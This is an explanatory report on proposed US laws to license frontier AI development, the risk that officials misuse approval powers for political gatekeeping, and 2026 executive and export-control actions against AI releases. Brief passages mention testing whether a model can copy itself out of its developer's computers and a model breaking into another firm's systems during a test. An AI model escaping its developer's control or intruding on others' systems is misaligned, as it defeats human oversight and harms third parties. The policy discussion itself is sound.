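# Licensing Frontier AI Development: The Proposed Laws and the Risk of Political Gatekeeping

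## What a license to train or release an AI model is, and how it could be misused

Frontier AI licensing would require developers of the most capable AI models to get the government's permission before they train a model, before they release it, or both. Acting without a required license would be illegal. Supporters want officials to be able to stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone. The worry is that officials could also use this power to stop a harmless model, for instance because its maker has annoyed the president or competes with a donor. Several bills before Congress in December 2026 would create such a power in the United States, but none of them is law.

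### From a Senate hearing in 2023 to the bills of 2026

Licensing entered the American debate on May 16, 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when a Senate subcommittee heard from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for doubting current AI methods; and Christina Montgomery of IBM. In the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman asks for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, including one for whether a model can copy itself out of its maker's computers, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), made a softer request, suggesting that the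 government consider "licensing or registration requirements", although registration is quite different from licensing.

Not everyone at the hearing agreed. Montgomery wanted rules for risky uses of AI more than for the models themselves, and would say only that some tools might need a license. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said regulated interests usually end up controlling the agencies meant to watch them, and asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. He still joined the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, in proposing a legislative framework that included licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval might work, mentions that framework alongside testimony from Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, who also told the Senate the country needed a licensing regime.

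*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how the federal government later came to worry more about overregulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier models. Altman had also changed his position. In May 2025 he told senators that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*.

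The idea returned to Congress in 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft from Senate negotiators. That same week, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills as of December 4 that would let the government block dangerous models, and described one of them, the MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime.

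### Training runs, weights and operations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, though each bill sets the threshold differently. A developer makes one in a training run. Computers give the model a piece of text, have it predict what comes next, compare the prediction with the real continuation, and adjust the numbers inside the model to make its next prediction slightly better. They repeat this over trillions of words. These numbers, called weights, store what the model has learned. CSIS describes them as parameters that scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons.

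Weights are awkward for lawmakers to regulate because they are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Altman said in his written testimony that OpenAI did not share the weights of its most powerful models with anyone except its partner Microsoft; outside customers sent requests over the internet and got answers. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and after that no order can reliably recall the copies.

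Several United States bills measure the size of a training run by its operations, the count of arithmetic steps that the computers carry out. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of word-pieces in the training data)

The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. If a model uses only some of its weights for each word-piece, only those weights count. So a model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion word-pieces, takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations. That is just over the 10^26 threshold in several of the bills. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 100,000 chips would need about a month.

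Anyone drafting a statute could misread the usual abbreviation, FLOP, as a speed. The thresholds are totals for a whole training run, however long it takes, while operations per second measure how fast a chip works. CSIS makes this mistake when it spells out the thresholds as operations "per second". A law with the same error would regulate a data center's speed rather than the total computation used in training.

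Altman told the senators that a licensing threshold based on computation would be the easiest to write, but that one based on what a model can do would be more accurate. Asked for examples, he named the ability to change people's beliefs or behavior and the ability to help create new biological agents.

### Four points at which the state can demand permission

The earliest point at which a government could require a license is when a developer buys or rents chips. A training run of the size just described needs tens of thousands of specialized processors, and few companies sell or rent them. The United States already requires a license to export its most advanced AI chips to China. A domestic law could require developers to get permission to buy or rent more than a certain number of chips, or could put duties on the seller. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included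 obligations for companies that provide computing power. Officials acting this early would know very little about how the chips will be used, since the same chips can train a new model or serve an existing one to customers.

The next stage at which a government could require a license is the start of the training run. No model exists yet, so an application can only describe the company's plans, including the size of the run, how it will protect the weights and when it will pause to test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues for a license at this stage because thieves can steal a model, or insiders can leak it, before its release. Such a license could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run.

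The third point, internal use, is the easiest to overlook. A developer's staff can use a finished model to write code or run experiments long before anyone outside the company sees it. *Frontier AI Regulation* observed that this practice, along with small-scale trials by paid testers, blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. In a September 2026 letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

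The last stage is release, either to paying customers or to the whole world as a downloadable file. Officials can now test the finished model, much as drug regulators evaluate a finished medicine. But the developer has already spent all the money needed to build it. If it is refused permission on the eve of release, it is left with a finished model that earns nothing, whereas a refusal before it bought chips would have ended only a plan. Permission is therefore worth much more to the developer at this stage than at the beginning, which gives officials a stronger bargaining position.

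### How a license differs from other kinds of rule

People often use "licensing" loosely to mean any strict rule about AI. There are at least five other policy instruments, and most of them let a developer train or release a model without first getting permission.

| Instrument | What the law demands | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| License | Permission before the act | A new driver may not take a car out alone before the state issues a driver's license |
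| Registration | Notice to the government | Parents register the birth of a child |
| Mandatory testing | Tests and a report of the results | A water utility tests the tap water on a schedule |
| Audit | An outside check of records and controls | Accountants go through a listed company's books each year |
| Liability after harm | Compensation, if a court orders it | A ladder breaks and the buyer sues the maker |
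| Emergency order | An immediate halt | A health inspector closes a restaurant kitchen that evening |

Under a plain registration rule, a developer can proceed once it has notified the government, whereas a developer that needs a license must wait for approval, unless the statute counts silence as approval. The two also differ in who bears the burden of proof. In the approval systems that *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes as models, those for aircraft, drugs and nuclear power, the company must demonstrate safety before it may sell.

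Notification and testing rules can grow into licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval for particular runs. A requirement to hand over a model for testing gives the testers licensing power in practice if the developer may not release the model until they have finished.

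Altman relied on this distinction in his 2026 lobbying. Stanciuc (2026) reported in June, in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, that Altman wanted more money and scientists for testing at the Commerce Department, and no requirement for federal approval before a launch. In September OpenAI went further and supported mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An auditor can embarrass a company or report it, but whether a bad audit also stops a release depends on the rest of the statute.

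Senator Lindsey Graham gave the 2023 hearing a homely version of the contrast between licensing and liability. Nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it. Anybody can make a ladder, and if it fails the injured person can sue. (Graham added that ladders have standards as well, so the two approaches can live together.)

Emergency orders apply to models that already exist. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House proposal under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. That power does not depend on a licensing system, and a fully licensed company could still receive such an order.

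### Why every license leaves discretion

Discretion is an official's freedom to decide either way within the law. Marcus proposed requiring developers to show why a model's benefits outweigh its harms. Two honest officials could apply that test to the same file and reach opposite decisions, and a court would struggle to find either one wrong.

Altman proposed a narrower alternative, in which outside experts would check whether a model meets stated safety thresholds by reaching given percentages on given questions. This leaves much less room for discretion. But someone still has to choose the questions and decide how hard testers should try to make the model misbehave, whether an updated version counts as a new model, whether an application is complete, and whose application the staff will read first.

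Congress would probably want to leave licensing officials some discretion. Legislators cannot list every danger a future model might pose, and an official with no discretion would have to approve a model that passed the listed tests but was plainly dangerous in a way nobody had listed.

### Political gatekeeping in five forms

Political gatekeeping is using the power to approve or deny something to reward allies or hinder rivals and critics. Suppose a company called Larkspur has applied for a license to release a model, and its founder has been criticizing the administration on television.

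The official can refuse to give Larkspur a license. This is the most direct form of misuse and probably the riskiest for the official, because a refusal is a dated document that Larkspur can take to a judge.

An agency can also delay a license without formally refusing it, which draws less attention. It might ask for another round of tests, then for a clarification, then say that the responsible expert is on leave. A frontier model may be among the most capable for only a few months, so a three-month delay can do much of the damage of a refusal.

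The approval could also come with conditions. Some would serve the law's purpose, such as better protection of the model's weights against theft. Others might require Larkspur to drop a lawsuit, change how its model answers questions about the president, or give the government a cheap contract.

After granting licenses, a regulator can enforce the rules selectively. Suppose Larkspur and a competitor friendlier to the government both file an incident report late. The regulator sends the competitor a reminder but suspends Larkspur's license. Each decision may look defensible by itself, so the unfairness is visible only when someone compares them.

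The fifth form is the threat of any of these. For example, an official tells Larkspur's lawyer that the company's next application will need a lot of goodwill, and the founder stops giving interviews. The founder may stop even without such a remark, after seeing what happened to someone else. Larkspur then has no decision to appeal and perhaps no written record.

Officials can also use the same powers to do favors, by approving an application quickly, waiving a condition or overlooking a breach. Apart from the open threat, each of the five acts can also be innocent, since regulators do refuse bad applications and do run late, so whether an act is gatekeeping depends on the reason for it.

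### Who might gain and who might lose

Licensing gives the government in office leverage over an industry whose products many people consult. It can use that leverage to demand money, compliance or silence from AI companies.

The leading developers, by contrast, have an interest in facing fewer competitors. A rich company can hire a team of lawyers to get a license, but the same requirement may put a small company out of business. Altman acknowledged this in 2023 when he warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus called the danger regulatory capture, in which an agency appears to do something but mainly keeps out small companies. (Capture can also mean that an agency serves the officeholders above it instead of its legal purpose.) Blumenthal foresaw capture happening in a more ordinary way, because an agency without its own scientists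 cannot keep up with the companies' scientists, who "will run circles around" it.

These two parties can trade quick approvals for political support. They can also fall out. A market leader that has lost the administration's favor is in the same position as Larkspur but has more to lose.

Misuse of licensing could most obviously hurt rival firms, both newcomers and developers who publish their models' weights. It could also hurt critics, including executives who speak against the government and outside researchers who report a model's faults, if a licensed company can shut those researchers out and the agency does nothing. Universities are also at risk, though people drafting a law about giant companies may hardly consider them. They rent the same kinds of chips, usually without a compliance department. Many also depend on federal research grants, so a government that wanted to pressure a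 university over its AI work could use those grants as well as the license.

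## What the proposed laws would require

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Few would make a developer ask permission. One way to identify those that would is to suppose that Larkspur, the invented company whose founder criticizes the administration, has submitted every document the law demands and the responsible office never answers. Larkspur has to keep waiting if the law requires a license, but it can release its model if the law only lets officials prohibit one.

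Under a licensing law, an official could therefore hurt Larkspur just by delaying, whereas an official who only has the power to prohibit a model would have to sign an order. But a law of the second kind also allows a dangerous model to be released if the office is too understaffed or slow to prohibit it in time. The proposals since 2023 include both kinds of law, and a few fall somewhere in between.

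### Proposals that require approval before release

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework in September 2023, four months after the hearing with Altman. It would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body and follow its licensing rules. To hold a license, a company would have to run programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants.

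The senators did not specify whether a company would need a license before training a model or only before releasing it, whether one license would cover all of a company's models, or what would happen to a company whose application failed. Like Altman in his written testimony, they did not distinguish registration from licensing. The framework had no legal effect because it only described what the senators wanted in a bill.

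In April 2024 four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, sent their colleagues a more detailed framework. A developer would have to notify an oversight body before a very large training run and get a license before releasing the finished model. Reviewers would consider only whether the model had enough safeguards against helping someone with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The senators left open whether the overseer would be a new coordinating body, an existing department such as Commerce or Energy, or a new agency.

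The licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model might get a license for publication as a downloadable file, while a riskier one might get a license only for use by vetted customers. This is sensible safety policy because a model's danger depends partly on who can use it. But it also gives officials more ways to restrict an applicant. A company whose whole business depends on publishing its weights could suffer almost as much from a license limited to vetted customers as from a refusal, even though officials could truthfully say they had approved its application.

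The main licensing bill of 2026 is the MONITOR Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on December 3 as part of a "major AI safety package", in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system but rely on private auditors, called independent verification organizations, for the evaluations. A developer would therefore depend on an auditor's findings as well as an official's decision. Hashim and colleagues add that the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

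A developer that failed to get approval could not lawfully release its model, but if the rule covered only release, the developer could still use the model internally.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" who would work within AI companies and report the risks they found. MONITOR had no Republican backer the day after its introduction, when Hashim and colleagues compared the bills.

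### Proposals that let the government block a release

When Romney and his colleagues turned their framework into a bill, they replaced the license with a power to prohibit. Senator Maggie Hassan joined them as a sponsor, and they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in the U.S. Senate on December 19, 2024. The bill shows how much can depend on a step that the drafters leave out.

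A new office in the Commerce Department would design a test of whether a model makes chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats easier to create. A developer that wanted to release a covered model would run this test itself, send in the results and give written notice. The head of the office, an under secretary, could then choose to open a review of up to 90 days. If the review found that the model posed insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, the under secretary could prohibit its deployment and would have to explain why. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

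Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. A company that broke any other part of the law, for example by skipping the test, would face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

But no provision expressly requires the developer to wait for the review. The criminal penalty applies only to a model that the under secretary has already prohibited. Larkspur could finish the test on Monday, send its notice on Tuesday and publish the weights on Wednesday. If the under secretary prohibited the model in the twelfth week, strangers would have copied the weights long before then.

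The Commerce Department might close this gap without another vote in Congress, since another clause lets the Secretary set timelines for the developer's duties by regulation. The review takes up to 90 days and the under secretary then has five days to announce the result, so a rule requiring notice 95 days before release would cover the whole procedure. That rule would bring the bill close to a licensing law. Drafters who want only a power to prohibit should therefore limit the waiting period in the statute. If they want a license, the statute should require one explicitly.

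A second weakness in S. 5616's definitions is that the bill covers only models "accessible to users in the United States", and a model awaiting its first release is not accessible to users anywhere. A court would probably interpret the bill to cover unreleased models, because otherwise the office would have nothing to review before deployment, but a developer's lawyers would certainly raise the objection. The review excludes internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving someone access to the model outside the developer's custody.

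The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Department a similar blocking power and a much better view of the models. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They announced an outline on November 19, 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Beyer said they were still asking experts for comments. By December 4 they had a discussion draft, a text that members circulate for criticism before introducing it.

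According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against outsiders. For example, if a model broke into another company's computers during a test, that company could sue the developer even if an official had approved the model.

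This amounts to a license in practice if a developer has to wait until the evaluators finish. If it can proceed after a fixed number of days, the Secretary has to decide to stop the developer. An amendment should settle which rule applies if the draft does not.

The draft's timetable is also odd. Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary would get emergency halting powers almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. That may be reasonable if lawmakers fear a disaster next year, but it means the Secretary could stop a company's work before most of the standards and testing arrangements meant to inform that decision take effect.

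Senate leaders were discussing a blocking power too. A draft associated with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was reported in September. It would combine a blocking power with a duty of care, according to Stan, whose article drew on reporting by Reuters. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and courts usually apply it after something has gone wrong. The blocking power would let an official act before harm occurs. The draft would also override state AI laws.

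### Cooperation with government testers as the condition for release

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a different mechanism in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025. The Department of Energy would set up a program to test advanced AI systems, partly in classified settings, and their developers would have to take part. On request, a developer would have to give the department what it needed for its tests, including code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system, and a violation would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

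The fine of a million dollars a day is a minimum. The earlier bill, S. 5616, made the same figure a maximum, so an official could impose a token penalty for a late form. Under this bill, even a short, harmless lapse would cost at least a million dollars a day. A giant company could pay that for weeks, but a small one might not survive the first week, so an official could put more pressure on it by threatening to find a violation.

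Whether a developer can release a model depends on its cooperation with the department. If Larkspur gives the department everything it asks for, it can release the model even if the model does terribly in the tests. But if the model does well and Larkspur objects that a request for more data has nothing to do with safety, Larkspur may be in violation, and release would be unlawful until somebody settles the dispute. An official who wanted to obstruct the company could therefore keep asking for documents, however good the test results were.

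The bill might lead to licensing later, because the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with options that could go as far as nationalization. Some companies preferred a much lighter duty. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* noted that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had urged Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models and publish plans for reducing risks before release. Publishing a plan would not require developers to hand over their code or weights.

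### The FRONTIER Act and its licenses for auditors

The FRONTIER Act also includes a license, but it is for auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had earlier released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The new bill supplied legislative text for one part of that draft, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It was introduced on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after the draft's release, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill, H.R. 9925, started with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

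Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a developer's duties would grow with its size. A large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it looks for and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights from theft. It would have to follow the framework, explain any important change to it within 30 days, and pay an outside auditor to check its compliance each year. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other.

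Independent verification organizations would also assess the very largest developers. These organizations would need a license from an under secretary of commerce, who could revoke it. The assessment would cover the company's framework, governance, monitoring and handling of the risks it had found, so it would be closer to an inspection of the company than to a test of a model about to be released.

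The developer would still decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, but its framework has to explain how it reviews its test results before making either decision. If a verification organization found a deficiency, it would prescribe corrective action and check whether the developer had carried it out. The organization could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This exception gives the organization a good reason to document the faults it finds.

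Government influence over developers would thus be less direct than under MONITOR. An official could not refuse Larkspur a license to release its model, because none would be required. But the official could create problems for Larkspur's auditor, which could influence other auditors too.

By late 2026 Trahan had put forward a revised version of the bill. Obernolte had not formally signed on, but Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that she was still talking to him. Like MONITOR and SAFE, the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models, and it still relies on verification organizations. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

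The bill with the fewest rules is good news for developers worried about paperwork, but perhaps not for those worried about favoritism. Without a binding standard, an official who blocks a model has more discretion to decide what counts as dangerous, unless the clause that grants the blocking power supplies its own test.

Anthropic pushed in the other direction with a draft bill it had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law.

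### Which proposals reach training

MONITOR and S. 5616 would regulate the release of models. Under either, a developer could train a model of any size without government permission, and officials could not block a project they considered reckless by withholding a license. Only a few proposals would give the government control over training runs.

The most thorough proposal came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that published a model bill in 2024. A developer would need a permit from a new federal agency before training an AI system in the category of highest concern, and would also need permission to deploy it. Training without a permit would carry civil and criminal penalties. Makers of harmless specialized tools, such as weather forecasting systems, could claim an exemption by filing a short form. Nobody in Congress introduced the bill, but it remains useful to drafters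 because it sets out in statutory language what requiring a license before training would involve.

A developer would find it harder to contest a refusal before training than a refusal at release, because the agency would be judging only a plan. Without a finished model to test, the developer could never show that the model would have been safe.

The SAFE AI Act draft would regulate training differently. CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, could require developers to specify and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people directing the work.

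A bound on inputs might allow a developer whose last training run used 2 × 10^26 operations to triple that number within a year. The developer could then start a run of 6 × 10^26 operations without asking permission, but a run of 7 × 10^26 would be unlawful, however careful the company was. A bound on capabilities would be harder to apply, because the developer learns what a model can do only during training or afterward, and may need to stop a run because the model is more capable than expected.

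Such a limit is less open to favoritism than a permit if every company gets the same one, but the risk grows if CAISI can set a separate limit for each company. A rival with a limit of five times would pull ahead of Larkspur with a limit of three, and CAISI might have a plausible explanation for each number. The final text should therefore specify whether limits must be uniform and, if not, what CAISI may consider when setting them.

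The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) adds that the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

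Under a ban, unlike a license, no official can permit the forbidden thing, which on paper removes the opportunity to sell approvals. But somebody still has to decide whether a system has a precursor trait, and a company that gets a favorable answer can continue while its competitor stops. The more loosely the bill describes the traits, the more that decision resembles a licensing decision.

Emergency orders can also apply to development. One example is the SAFE draft's halting power, which Jacobs described as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The July version of FRONTIER also included an emergency authority. That version defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is present or impending, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. An emergency power based on these definitions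 could stop a training run even though no one needs a license to start it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security would order developers to use that ability in an emergency, Roll Call reported. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. (He is not the Senator Moran who sponsored S. 5616.) A developer can keep the ability to shut down a model that runs on computers it owns or rents, but not a model whose weights it has published.

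Other proposals impose duties during training without requiring permission to train. S. 5616 would have required developers to follow federal standards for adversarial testing and for protecting weights while they built a model. Owners of very large data centers would have had to report the centers' locations, and sellers of advanced chips and computing services would have had to check the identity of foreign customers. The July FRONTIER Act counts a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training a large enough model, so the company's paperwork can start before it has anything to release. The version of the Secure AI Act that Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in May 2024 was further from licensing. It dealt with tracking security flaws and incidents in AI systems and with a research center at the National Security Agency.

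### State laws and the end of the congressional session

Developers might need permission from states as well as from Washington. The July version of FRONTIER would have replaced state rules with national ones. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, welcomed an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The reported Senate draft took the same approach. By December the politics had changed, and none of the three bills compared by Hashim and colleagues would override stronger state laws. Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling".

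A bill that keeps state laws in place could work for or against an unpopular developer. If a captured federal office approves a friendly company's dangerous model, a state can still enforce its own stricter law. But a developer with federal approval could also face a hostile governor. The bill has to be read together with the state laws to know how many officials can stop a release.

Any bill pending in December 2026 will lapse unless it becomes law before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. S. 5616 lapsed this way about two weeks after its introduction, and MONITOR was introduced with a month left. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill in the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses, but it will have a new number and may have new sponsors and clauses. The table shows where each proposal stood on December 5, 2026.

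| Proposal | Act that needs permission | Who decides | After a refusal or breach | Reach into training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Developing or offering sophisticated models; timing left open | Independent oversight body | Not specified | Unclear | Framework only |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | Release | Overseer left open | No release, or release to fewer users | Notice before large runs | Led to S. 5616 |
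| Center for AI Policy model bill, 2024 | Training and release | New federal agency | Civil and criminal penalties for acting without a permit | Permit before training | Never introduced |
| Secure AI Act, May 2024 version | None | No approval role | No refusal possible | None | Lapsed January 2025 |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | None, but officials can prohibit release | Under secretary in Commerce | Up to 10 years in prison for releasing a prohibited model | Testing and security standards | Lapsed January 2025 |
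| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Release, on condition of cooperating with tests | Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day | No permit | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None for developers; auditors need a license | Under secretary in Commerce licenses auditors | Corrective action for deficiencies | Risk frameworks; emergency authority | Introduced as H.R. 9925 |
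| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | None | Homeland Security gives emergency orders | Model shut down | No permit | Introduced |
| Thune–Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | None reported, but officials could block models | Federal government | Model blocked | None reported | Reported draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | None; outright ban | New Department of AI polices it | Development unlawful | Ban and pause | Introduced |
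| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | None reported, but officials could block models | New regulator in Commerce | Model blocked | None reported | Put forward by Trahan |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Models must meet federal standards; officials can block release | Commerce Secretary and CAISI | Release blocked; civil penalties | Bounds on growth or inputs; emergency halts | Discussion draft |
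| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Release | New regulator in Commerce | No lawful release | No training license reported | Introduced December 3 |

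## How models were approved in 2026 without a licensing law

None of these bills was law in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and the White House persuaded OpenAI to keep its next one from the general public for 13 days. The administration denies that it licenses AI models. Critics call its actions de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for official approval that no statute requires.

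### Mythos and the June executive order

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software extraordinarily fast. Attackers could use that ability to break into computers, so Anthropic withheld the model from the public and offered it for defensive work to organizations it chose, through a program called Project Glasswing. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes Mythos as the first model to cause panic and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its capabilities by early May.

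The administration took office promising to leave AI companies alone, but it moved in small steps toward reviewing their models. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). President Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but canceled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

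The president signed a version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns the defense of computer systems. Its third section deals with new models and gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who would get it early.

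Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. Press accounts usually describe them as the 30 days before public release, but the public could wait much longer. If the government takes all 30 days and the partners then have the model to themselves for three weeks, the public gets it after 51 days.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limits only how officials may read that section. It does not stop an agency from demanding a license under another law, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have. The disclaimer is therefore narrower than the bar on mandatory licensing that a White House official later described. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue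 the government for violating the disclaimer.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

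Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before it gave any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

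The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

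Mayer Brown thought both grounds stretched the law. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would grant the power over remote access that Lutnick assumed he had. The regulation on military intelligence deals with particular countries, but the license requirement applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the order. In a June 18 letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) told Lutnick that he appeared to have made "a significant new application" of export control powers.

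The government did not publish the letter, so the public learned its reasons from news reports. Reuters obtained a copy and reported that Lutnick cited the risk of Chinese and Russian military intelligence exploiting the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Bloomberg, which had also seen a copy, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named the danger that the regulation requires him to cite but gave no facts about these two models.

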